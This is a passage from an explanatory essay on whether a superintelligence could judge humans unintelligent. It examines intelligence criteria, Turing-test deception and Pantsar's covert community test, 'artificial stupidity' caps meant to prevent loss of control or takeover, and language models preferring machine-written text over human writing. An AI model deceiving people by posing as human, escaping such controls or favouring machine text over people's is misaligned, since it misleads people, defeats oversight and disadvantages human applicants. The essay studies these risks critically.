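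The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives the best example. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. LeCun imagines cutting the nerve and inserting a device that reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. The device destroys no information, and a program could in principle recover the original order, because fibres from neighbouring points in the eye tend to be active together. But LeCun is sure that a human brain, even a baby's, would never learn to see as well as before, because its wiring depends on neighbouring signals arriving side by side.

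That is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish people from machines. LeCun compares the visual cortex to a convolutional network, a common kind of image-recognition program that also relies on neighbouring pixels staying next to each other. Scrambling the program's input in the same way would presumably handicap it too.

Yampolskiy also treats tools unequally. He considers only people without computers, whereas his general AI includes every specialised program. The machine may therefore use a program that reads retinas, but a doctor may not use the same program. He concedes that an AI with all the abilities of 2020's programs would outperform any one person on average, but "perhaps not humanity as a whole".

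Even if every step of the argument held, it would show only that humans aren't fully general. An examiner would need a separate argument to conclude that they aren't intelligent. Yampolskiy himself calls people and animals general within limited sets of domains, and he quotes Chollet's view that general intelligence is a spectrum.

### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

On a podcast in December 2025, Yann LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" and said that humans seem general only to themselves. His example was chess, at which "we suck" because humans lack the memory to search through enough lines of play, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

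Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors apply this to Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he isn't objectively good at chess, since the best programs beat him easily and such programs aren't particularly hard to write. In their view, he seems good because we compare him with other people, who are bad at it. They think people make the same mistake with generality when they define it in human terms and then hold up humans as the model of it.

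The charge of circularity is fair, but the chess example is weaker than it seems. If losing to a stronger player made somebody bad at chess, today's best program would become bad as soon as a better one came out. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that perfect play is a fixed standard that doesn't depend on people. But nobody knows what perfect play looks like from the opening position, and no level of play below it is a natural threshold for "good".

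Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view the brain is roughly a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Turing described in the 1930s, so it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Similarly, Turing's clerk can work through any program by hand if he has unlimited paper. A person could work through the superintelligence's program in the same way, but at one step a second, they would need 120 years to do what a machine running at a quadrillion steps a second does in about four microseconds.

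Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are general even in this sense, and add that with limited time, memory and attention, we can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Searle's Chinese room illustrates another difficulty. The clerk may understand nothing of what he is working out, so being able to carry out any program is not the same as being able to learn anything.

Hassabis's other argument is better. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. A test that ranks chess players doesn't measure the ability to invent chess. An examiner that tested people only on tasks it found interesting could likewise miss much of what they can do.

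### Whether a word can lose all its examples

If the examiner finds that humans are not intelligent, a natural reply is that it is using the word differently from us, like somebody who denies that the metre stick in Paris is a metre long. After all, children learn what "intelligent" means largely from people who work things out, such as a cousin who mends a radio or a classmate who solves a puzzle.

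In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) assume that humans have general intelligence. They call the opposite view "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen gives their conclusion in an article by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". A sceptic who accepts this claim but is certain that language models don't have general intelligence has to conclude that people don't have it either, so the assumption about humans needs a defence.

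In the 1920s the physicist Arthur Eddington described his table as mostly empty space, which suggested that it wasn't really solid. The philosopher Susan Stebbing objected that we learn what "solid" means from things like tables, so if tables aren't solid, the word has no clear meaning. Physics had explained why tables are solid, not shown that they aren't. Similarly, a superintelligence that worked out exactly how people think would have explained their intelligence, and would be wrong to conclude that they had none. Turing's remark about finding out the rules suggests that it might make this mistake.

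But a word can turn out not to apply to any of its supposed examples. People once called particular women witches because they believed these women had magical powers. The belief was false, and there were no witches. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but when physicists learned to split atoms, they concluded that atoms could be divided rather than that there were no atoms.

Hardly anyone uses "intelligent" to mean "able to learn anything". If that were its meaning, an examiner might find that no humans are intelligent, just as we found that nobody accused of witchcraft was a witch. But people can mend radios and prove theorems, whatever theory explains how they do it, so "intelligent" is probably more like "atom", a word we kept using for the same things after learning that they could be split.

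The examiner might still find that the examples have less in common than we thought. In 1863 a French mineralogist showed that "jade" covered two different minerals, though both were still jade. Similarly, a superintelligence could discover that human intelligence is several abilities with little connection between them. This would correct our ideas about intelligence, but it would not mean that people lack those abilities.

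A negative verdict is also persuasive partly because it confuses "less intelligent" with "not intelligent". A woman who is 1.5 metres tall is shorter than a basketball player, and most people wouldn't call her tall, but she still has a height. A superintelligence could easily show that people are less intelligent than it is. To say that they aren't intelligent, in the way that the woman isn't tall, it would have to choose a cut-off, and the answer would depend on that choice. To say that they have no intelligence at all, it would have to show that they fall below even the lowest cut-off, which would be hard because people built the first computers.

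### Generalisation, adaptability and reasoning

An examiner that wanted a criterion people would recognise could start with what researchers mean by the word. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields completed a survey between November 2024 and January 2025. They ticked the criteria that mattered to their own use of "intelligence", and then those that they thought current language models lacked. These three criteria came out on top, with the shares in per cent:

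| Criterion | Working definition | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Successfully handling new types of data and situations | 86 | 54 |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks | 83 | 55 |
| Reasoning | Logical inference, such as deduction | 83 | 59 |

Almost all the survey's respondents called average human adults intelligent. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped when the questions moved from their backgrounds to intelligence. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers who care about the subject find it hard to say what they mean by intelligence.

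People generalise well by their own standards. They can pick up an unfamiliar game without instructions, as ARC-AGI-3 requires. But they can fail when a problem changes slightly. In the travelling salesperson problem, the solver has to find the shortest route through a set of points. Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, reports that people do much worse if they have to find the longest route instead. They then do worse than a very simple rule: always go to the farthest point not yet on the route.

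Human adaptability also has narrow limits. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that a person moved to interstellar space, the deep sea or the middle of the sky would fail at almost all of their plans. People do visit some of these places, but in vehicles that reproduce some of the conditions on the Earth's surface. An examiner could count this as a brilliant adaptation or as a way of avoiding the need to adapt, and the survey's definition doesn't settle which.

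Reasoning is probably the weakest of the three. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4 or just E, so a strict examiner might fail most of humanity on this one puzzle.

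So people meet all three criteria to some extent, but the survey sets no threshold for intelligence. The respondents' own judgments don't always follow from these criteria. More of them called ants intelligent than called language models intelligent, though they are unlikely to have thought ants were better at logical inference. Perhaps they were giving weight to perception, or to being alive. One respondent wrote that the spectrum of intelligence is "by definition" centred on humans. The survey is good evidence of what people mean by the word, but a machine could accept every figure in it and still reject the human standard. Even among the respondents, 62 per cent didn't believe that an adequate test of intelligence exists.

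### Attempting, failing and revising

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) proposes a criterion meant to apply equally to people and machines. It holds that intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished answer is only a trace of that activity. A published proof, for example, leaves out the approaches the mathematician tried and abandoned, although these were most of the work. By this criterion, the human errors listed in GPT-3's essay count in our favour, because people also revised mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that the Sun went round the Earth.

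Richardson and colleagues divide the process into seven features. A solver makes and revises attempts, returns to the problem over time, tolerates uncertainty, and responds when the material resists. It also judges which problems are worth working on, answers others' objections, and changes as a result of the work. Some of these features occur in organisms very different from humans. Honeybee scouts advertise rival nest sites and signal to stop recruitment to competing ones, until the evidence favours a single site. A slime mould avoids places it has already explored by detecting the slime it left there.

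To measure the process, the paper proposes audits that give people and machines the same task and score their steps. One audit uses a problem with too little information, such as when a train will arrive if it leaves at noon and travels at 80 kilometres an hour. A good solver notices that the distance is missing. Another introduces an objection to the solver's answer halfway through, to see whether the solver engages with it or just gives in. The paper is theoretical and reports no audit results.

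People would probably do well on a test for these features, partly because Richardson and colleagues took them largely from accounts of how human scientists, artists and craftspeople work. One feature is answering to others, and their examples of it include Socratic dialogue and peer review. They judge that current AI agents show some of the features, only appear to show others, and never frame the problem they are solving.

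People can skip the process too. Richardson and colleagues cite an experiment in which secondary-school students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more mathematics practice problems. Once the tool was removed, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. An audit of a student who copied an answer from the tool would show hardly any attempting or revising. It would accurately describe what the student did, but the student might have been able to do the work.

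Richardson and colleagues accept that, under this criterion, a solver with a worse answer could outscore one with a better answer by going through a fuller process. A superintelligent examiner that saw the solution immediately would have little to revise, so it could itself fail, much as helicopters fail the islanders' test for flight. One could reply that it must have tried and failed earlier or internally, but an audit that has to assume this whenever the answer is good is no longer measuring the process. People would have little reason to accept fast multiplication as a test of their intelligence, and a superintelligence would have as little reason to accept this criterion.

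### Whether minds have a single ranking

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the search for one scale is a mistake. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. To turn this into a single number, an examiner would have to sort all the goals and environments into types, measure success in each type, and decide how much each type counts. They imagine a Model X that gives some system a score of 3.56. There will always be a Model Y, about equally plausible, that gives it a very different score. The choice of reference machine caused the same problem for Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure.

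But sometimes the weights don't matter. Suppose that an examiner scores 9, 8 and 9 on three kinds of task and a person scores 3, 4 and 2. The examiner scores higher overall however we weight the tasks. A superintelligence by definition exceeds people in virtually all domains, so only very unusual weights could reverse the order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would answer that such a system is unlikely to exist, and that we should expect machines far better than people at many things and worse at others. They may be right about the machines we'll get, but this doesn't show that no two minds could be ranked.

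Chilson and Schwitzgebel are also a little quick to dismiss general intelligence within our own species. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have separate intellectual abilities that correlate poorly. This view is controversial, because psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single score can be a useful summary of a person's abilities. That doesn't mean a single score would work for a dolphin or a computer, and on this point their argument seems strong.

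They suggest calling human intelligence "familiar" and machine intelligence "strange", and admit that these labels describe only how similar each is to us. To a superintelligence, people would be the strange ones. They warn that the stranger a mind is, the easier it is to miss what it is doing. Octopuses are hard for us to assess partly because we can barely tell what they want.

This view makes it almost impossible to find that humans aren't intelligent. People use information to achieve goals in some environments, so they have some intelligence, and the only remaining questions are which goals and which environments. But slime moulds also meet this standard, so meeting it doesn't mean much by itself.

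### What the examiner would need in order to judge fairly

The examiner would need to find out what people can do, and what they did on one occasion may be a poor guide to that. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in the 1960s. Speakers know the grammar of their language (competence), but when they use it (performance) they still lose track of long sentences or stumble when tired. The witness in Turing's paper got one digit of the sum wrong, which looks like a slip in carrying. An examiner could check by setting more sums or asking how the witness got the answer.

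Wason's puzzle shows that a single performance can be misleading. Suppose the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over 18, and the cards show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16". The puzzle has the same logical form as before, but now most people correctly turn over "beer" and "16". An examiner that had seen only the version with letters and numbers would conclude that people can't do this kind of reasoning. Seeing both versions would show it that they can, but that their success depends a lot on the subject.

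People have made the same mistake about machines. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that nobody sees a difference, yet an image-recognition program will mislabel it. Some critics took this as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study that found such programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which we don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence, even though our mistakes might look ridiculous to a being that doesn't make them.

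To judge competence, an examiner must decide how much help to give. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any program, so the examiner would learn nothing. If the person had no paper, the examiner might mistake a small working memory for an inability to reason. People who study the mind could reasonably disagree about whether working memory is an obstacle to human intelligence or part of it. Richardson and colleagues would object to the whole approach, because they define intelligence as an activity and "not a stored competence inferred from its results". But a mathematician is still intelligent when she is asleep, so an examiner needs to consider what she could do when awake.

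The examiner would also have to allow for speed and for the medium of the test. A machine might ask a thousand questions in a second, by radio, and record that the human answered none. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say it would be just as unfair for us to judge a language model after leaving its server in a desert without power, or for a dolphin to blame us for our poor skills in its environment. The questions would have to reach people through senses they have, at a pace they can follow. But speed sometimes matters, since a correct decision about a falling glass is useless after the glass has landed. The examiner could report timed and untimed results separately and leave open how much the difference matters.

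Finally, the examiner would need a criterion it could justify to others. It couldn't call people unintelligent merely because it outperforms them. By that rule, at most one mind could be intelligent at a time, and the examiner would itself become unintelligent once a more capable machine appeared. If it chose a fixed threshold instead, it should be able to explain why it set the threshold there rather than just above the best human score.

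Even if people could not follow a superintelligence's explanation of its criterion for intelligence, they could ask it for predictions. Human test-makers defend their tests partly by showing that scores predict something else, such as success at school. A superintelligence could use its criterion to predict which people, animals and machines would manage some new task, and people could check the results. If the predictions came true, the criterion would be measuring something real, but the superintelligence would still have to persuade people that the task had anything to do with intelligence.

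## Safety consequences of human-based tests and machine judges

A test can affect people's safety even if people disagree about what it measures. Developers may build machines to pass it, and companies may let machine judges choose between people. Researchers have measured how well machines pass for human and how strongly language models prefer machine-written text. They can still only conjecture about what a machine far more capable than people would do and how it ought to treat them.

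### Rewarding deception

A machine passes the Turing test by making a judge believe something false. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, asks why this should count as a sign of intelligence. Many birds pretend to be injured to draw predators away, which biologists usually attribute to instinct. But an intelligent machine might be bad at impersonation, because developers mostly want people to know when they are dealing with one.

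Pantsar gives the chatbot Eugene Goostman as an example of what the test encourages. It convinced 33 per cent of the judges at a 2014 event that it was human. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could excuse its odd answers as those of a child writing in a foreign language.

Turing hid the witnesses to keep prejudice out of the verdict, and Pantsar has no quarrel with that. He objects to designing a machine's answers to mislead. His alternative, the community-based intelligence test, has three stages:

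1. The organisers enter a machine in an online community under a humanlike identity, perhaps with a name and an email address, without telling the members.
2. The machine does what the members do. Among mathematicians, it might write papers and correspond about them for a couple of years.
3. The organisers find out whether the members recognised the machine.

If the machine joined with some new human members, the others try to pick it out. If it joined alone, they could rate the intelligence of several members, and the machine passes if they rate it no lower than the rest. Pantsar wouldn't ask them directly whether the machine is human, because that question makes people suspicious of everybody.

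The members must not know about the test beforehand, or they could ask the newcomer whether it is a computer. A machine that nobody had trained to deceive would say yes. Pantsar would count this as a failure, since whoever asked must already have suspected something. So a machine can still fail by being honest, like the one whose morals forbid it to lie in Turing's game.

The test also moves some of the deception from the machine to the organisers, who would mislead a whole community for as long as it ran. Pantsar acknowledges the ethical problems and says there are no plans to run the test, so nobody knows how well it would work. The version based on ratings looks better than the one based on detection, because a mathematician can admire a proof regardless of who wrote it. In a reversed test, a person would join a community of machines, which might rate the person's proofs fairly but would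 probably recognise the author as human from the slow replies.

Passing for human also has criminal uses. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) mentions fraud and political manipulation, and suggests that the imitation game could serve as a "red flag" for chatbots able to take advantage of people. The paper's experiment gave little cause for alarm, since only one judge chose the wrong witness in the 37 games analysed, in which GPT-4-Turbo played against a person with no time limit. But GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and the newer ones that Jones and Bergen tested did far better when given a persona.

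Even a machine that clearly fails the test might still deceive people outside it. The judges knew that one witness was a machine and could question both for as long as they liked, whereas a fraud victim has no particular reason to suspect a machine.

A typed test also leaves out voices and faces. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, cite a fraudster who cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained about $243,000, and another who used a faked video to obtain about $287,000. As one defence, they suggest that colleagues agree in person on a question only an insider would understand. An employee who asks a caller this question acts as the judge in a very short imitation game.

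### Measuring danger on a human scale

Measuring machines against human performance can make a dangerous one look safe. Suppose a system matches the average person on nine kinds of task but beats every expert at a tenth, breaking into computers. Its overall score might be close to the human average, even though its skill at breaking into computers could alone make it dangerous. Calling the system "human-level" would hide this. Yampolskiy had already objected to using that label interchangeably with "general".

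Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, blames the assumption that a mind we create must resemble ours. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Similar behaviour can come from quite different abilities. Some fish reportedly pass the mirror test of self-recognition, as great apes do, but that doesn't show that a fish is as self-aware as an ape.
2. A system that has to cope with a complex environment adapts best by trying things out and keeping what works, with as few outside restrictions as possible.
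3. Such a system would come to form its own intentions and reinterpret its basic goal. An animal with a drive to survive has to find out for itself what to eat, because a drive towards one particular food could starve it.
4. Machines can adapt much faster than biological species, so any initial difference between their aims and ours would grow.

Dolgikh calls the result an evolutionary gap. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a summary of the published version, recommends asking where such systems are heading instead of whether they are like us.

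The first step is convincing, but the second relies on an inequality that proves less than it seems to. Let V be all the adaptations open to a system, V_R the smaller set that its makers allow, and Ω(v) how well an adaptation v serves the system's goal. Then

max Ω over V ≥ max Ω over V_R

This means that a restriction can't improve the best available result, but it needn't make it worse. If three adaptations score 5, 7 and 9, forbidding the first leaves the best score at 9. Ω also measures success by the system's own goal, so a restriction that lowers Ω may be what people want. Developers might still remove restrictions in the hope of better performance, but it doesn't follow from the inequality that they will.

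The fourth step is also doubtful, because a difference in speed doesn't by itself make two minds diverge. A fast student and a slow one may reach the same opinions. In Dolgikh's formula, the distance between minds grows with the difference in speed, but he assumes this relation and presents the whole scenario as a conjecture.

In his only test, which was informal, a GPT model couldn't make sense of a badly punctuated question about which of two made-up things was larger. Current models have little trouble with such questions. A machine's failure on a human test may therefore be a poor guide to what its successor will do, which is also a safety problem.

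Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed human ability as a ceiling for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle a very wide range of tasks. They call a machine artificially stupid at a task if its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability. Video games already do this, for example when a computer opponent with perfect aim misses its first shot on purpose so that the player knows where the attack is coming from.

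Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted an AGI to be no more capable than an average person, so that people wouldn't lose control of it. Their recommendations include limits on:

- **Storage.** They estimate that the brain holds at most about 10¹⁵ bits, but would allow an AGI far less. They consider anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the system could then keep its own copy of Wikipedia.
- **Working memory.** People can keep only about seven items in mind, so the system would have a similarly small working memory.
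- **Speed.** The system would take longer to decide when there was more uncertainty about the options, as people do. Eight equally likely options involve 3 bits of uncertainty, and two involve only 1.
- **Self-improvement.** The designers would forbid the system to rewrite its own code, and might encrypt the code as well.
- **Rationality.** The designers would build in human biases. The planning fallacy, which makes people too optimistic about their plans, would spoil any plan to take over. The spotlight effect would make the system overestimate how many people were watching it.

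The biases are probably the weakest part of the proposal. People have always been prone to the planning fallacy, and it has not stopped some of them from seizing power. A tendency to adopt a group's values is only as safe as those values. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves warn that some biases can lead to irrational behaviour.

They also admit that their design assumes the first AGI will be a neural network that emulates the brain. Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult, and may conflict with corrigibility, a system's openness to correction by people. A machine under such heavy limits might not be generally intelligent. The design also offers no way to make a superintelligence safe.

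Human limits are also hard to describe precisely enough for a machine to copy. With a complete description of what people can answer and how quickly, a machine could pass the Turing test, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy conclude that writing the description is at least as hard as building a machine that passes.

The storage limit is less restrictive than it once seemed. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it would fit within the limit, yet it can answer questions on almost every subject. Limiting each machine's storage also doesn't limit the number of machines. A thousand copies of a human-level system might together achieve far more than any person, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy's own list of kinds of superintelligence includes one made up of many smaller minds.

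Aliman and colleagues, who include Yampolskiy, later compared artificial stupidity with a rival approach called eternal creativity. It distinguishes systems by whether they can consciously create and understand explanations, rather than regulating them by their level of intelligence. According to Aliman and colleagues, only people can do this so far. A machine with this ability would be unpredictable however intelligent it was, and would deserve rights comparable to ours. The approach is therefore to improve the abilities of people and machines together and correct problems as they arise.

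A cap on memory probably would not make a creative machine predictable. But there is no agreed test for conscious understanding, and the claim that machines without it are controllable seems optimistic. No experiment has shown that either approach would keep a powerful system safe.

### A preference for machine-written text

Machine judges can mistake people for machines, and detectors can wrongly flag honest writers' work as machine-written. A machine judge can also put people at a disadvantage without trying to identify anyone. Laurito, Davis and colleagues measured this in *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025). They had language models choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films based on descriptions. A person had written one description and a language model had written the other, and the models choosing weren't told which was which.

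The researchers tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, according to Heise's *AI systems prefer their own texts*. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time, Dataconomy reports.

The models preferred items with machine-written descriptions in all three categories, most strongly for products. They chose a product described by GPT-4 over one described by a person 89 per cent of the time.

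This might only mean that GPT-4 writes better descriptions. To check, the researchers asked people to make similar choices without knowing who had written each description. People chose the products that GPT-4 had described much less often than the models did, so the quality that human readers noticed can't fully explain the models' preference. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a pleasing description makes the product itself seem better. The comparison with people depends on the quality of the sample of human judges, which the researchers discussed again in a reply to a letter by Yu.

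The preprint's original title had models favouring "their own" content, which suggests that each model is loyal to itself. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed the results and found no detectable premium for a model's own text. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that two models, A and B, choose machine-written descriptions over human ones at these rates, in per cent:

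| Model that chooses | Description by A | Description by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 |
| B | 75 | 65 |

Both models prefer machine-written text, and both choose model A's text more often than model B's, by the same ten points. Their rates for their own text add up to 145, as do their rates for each other's, so neither model shows favouritism towards its own text.

The re-analysis checks how to interpret the original data and does not replicate the study with new data. *AI Self Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* defines self-preference as a model favouring its own text over text by people or by other models, which covers both effects. An applicant who writes her own CV has little reason to care which effect is at work, since either could put her behind applicants who used a model. The distinction matters more to those applicants, because knowing which model the employer uses would help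 them only if that model favours its own text over other models' text.

Laurito and colleagues worry that markets with many AI buyers could discriminate against people in general. Their experiments, which used models from 2024 or earlier, measured choices between descriptions, not lost sales or jobs. People can also have a model rewrite their writing, so the disadvantage might fall mainly on those who can't afford to or would rather not.

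### Whether a low score could lower people's standing

A superintelligence that judged people to be unintelligent could do much greater harm if it also decided that they mattered less. Philosophers discuss this question in terms of moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. Most philosophers give persons a high status, which forbids sacrificing one merely to benefit others.

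Allen Buchanan (2009), in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, asked whether biologically enhanced people would have a higher moral status than everyone else. He argued that they wouldn't, because the status of persons depends on a threshold. Anyone who can respond to moral reasons and answer for their actions is a person, and doing this more skilfully doesn't make someone more of a person. John Rawls had used the comparison of a circle, in which points near the centre are no more inside than points near the edge. If Buchanan is right, a superintelligence could at most be our equal in moral status.

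Nicholas Agar disagreed in *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?* (2013). Stones have no moral status, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more. Agar sees no reason why the series should end with us. Buchanan had challenged anyone who believed in a higher status to describe it, but Agar thinks we shouldn't expect to be able to describe it, just as a mouse couldn't describe what makes someone a person. He concludes that we should avoid creating "post-persons", beings with this higher status, because they might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for a very great benefit to themselves.

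Three cases are not many to extrapolate from. We can also name the ability gained at each earlier step, first feeling and then reasoning about what to do. Unless someone can name the next one, we can't check whether a particular machine has it. Agar may still be right that a higher status is possible, and no experiment could settle the matter. But a superintelligent examiner couldn't prove its higher status just by outscoring us, because it would have to show that its test measured an ability on which status depends.

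A low score wouldn't put people below Buchanan's threshold either. Someone who loses to every chess program can still keep a promise or explain why a lie was wrong. We already accept that a man with an IQ of 85 has the same right not to be killed as a woman with an IQ of 130. Babies can't yet answer for their actions, which is a difficulty for Buchanan's view, but hardly anyone concludes that they don't matter. Many philosophers think the ability to suffer matters morally in its own right, and an intelligence test doesn't measure that.

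More specific rights are less secure. Most countries already require some competence of people who want to drive, sign contracts or manage their own money. If machines came to run the economy, contracts might become so complicated that hardly anyone could understand them. A rule that people must understand what they sign would then bar most people from signing contracts, even though their moral status had not changed.

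### Giving instructions to a superintelligence

A superintelligence might respect people and want to help them, and still be hard to instruct. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, sets moral status aside and assumes that we can make such a machine follow instructions. His worry is that it would have options no human has thought of, and that our concepts would fit them badly. He can't give an example, because then a human would have thought of it. Instead, he imagines humans whose task is to serve ants, and writes their memoirs:

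| What guides the humans | What they do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that ants understand | Build bridges and spear anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans have never studied disease |
| Satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony | Farm anteaters and release them beside colonies | Some anteaters eat many ants before the humans kill them |
| Permission only to give information | Tell the ants where food and predators are | They can't explain an infection to ants |
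| Permission only for actions that ants recognise | Lead infected ants away from the colony | They may not use an antifungal |
| A ban on changing ant hills | Put other planets to work defending the ants | The ants can never live anywhere else |
| What the ants would want if they understood | Set up a council, which sends some ants into space at close to the speed of light | The council is guessing |

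Conitzer doubts that the question posed in the last arrangement has an answer, even though that arrangement sounds the most respectful. The ants would have to become very different to understand space travel, and those cleverer ants might not want what the current ants want.

Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, often propose methods that resemble one of these arrangements. Conitzer doesn't think their work is useless. He suspects many of these researchers have a less extreme machine in mind, such as one far better than people at engineering but worse at some other things. Such a machine could still kill everyone, and our concepts might be good enough to instruct it.

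He also considers whether a superintelligence might be close enough to us that people, with enough time and help, could understand any choice well enough to have a say. He is sceptical, and points out that after a century we still don't have a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. However, engineers use quantum physics successfully without that grasp, and a patient can make a sensible decision about a drug from its likely effects without knowing any chemistry. Unlike ants, people can also give general instructions, such as "don't harm us" or "ask us first". An instruction not to harm ants would probably have ruled out the anteater releases, but it would help less with an option where it is unclear what counts as harm, such as changing the ants so that they could live on other planets.

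Some people might prefer to let the superintelligence decide. Conitzer thinks we could feel more comfortable about this if moral realism is true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong, because a superintelligence would be more likely than us to discover them. But we might not like what it discovered. Conitzer imagines that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.
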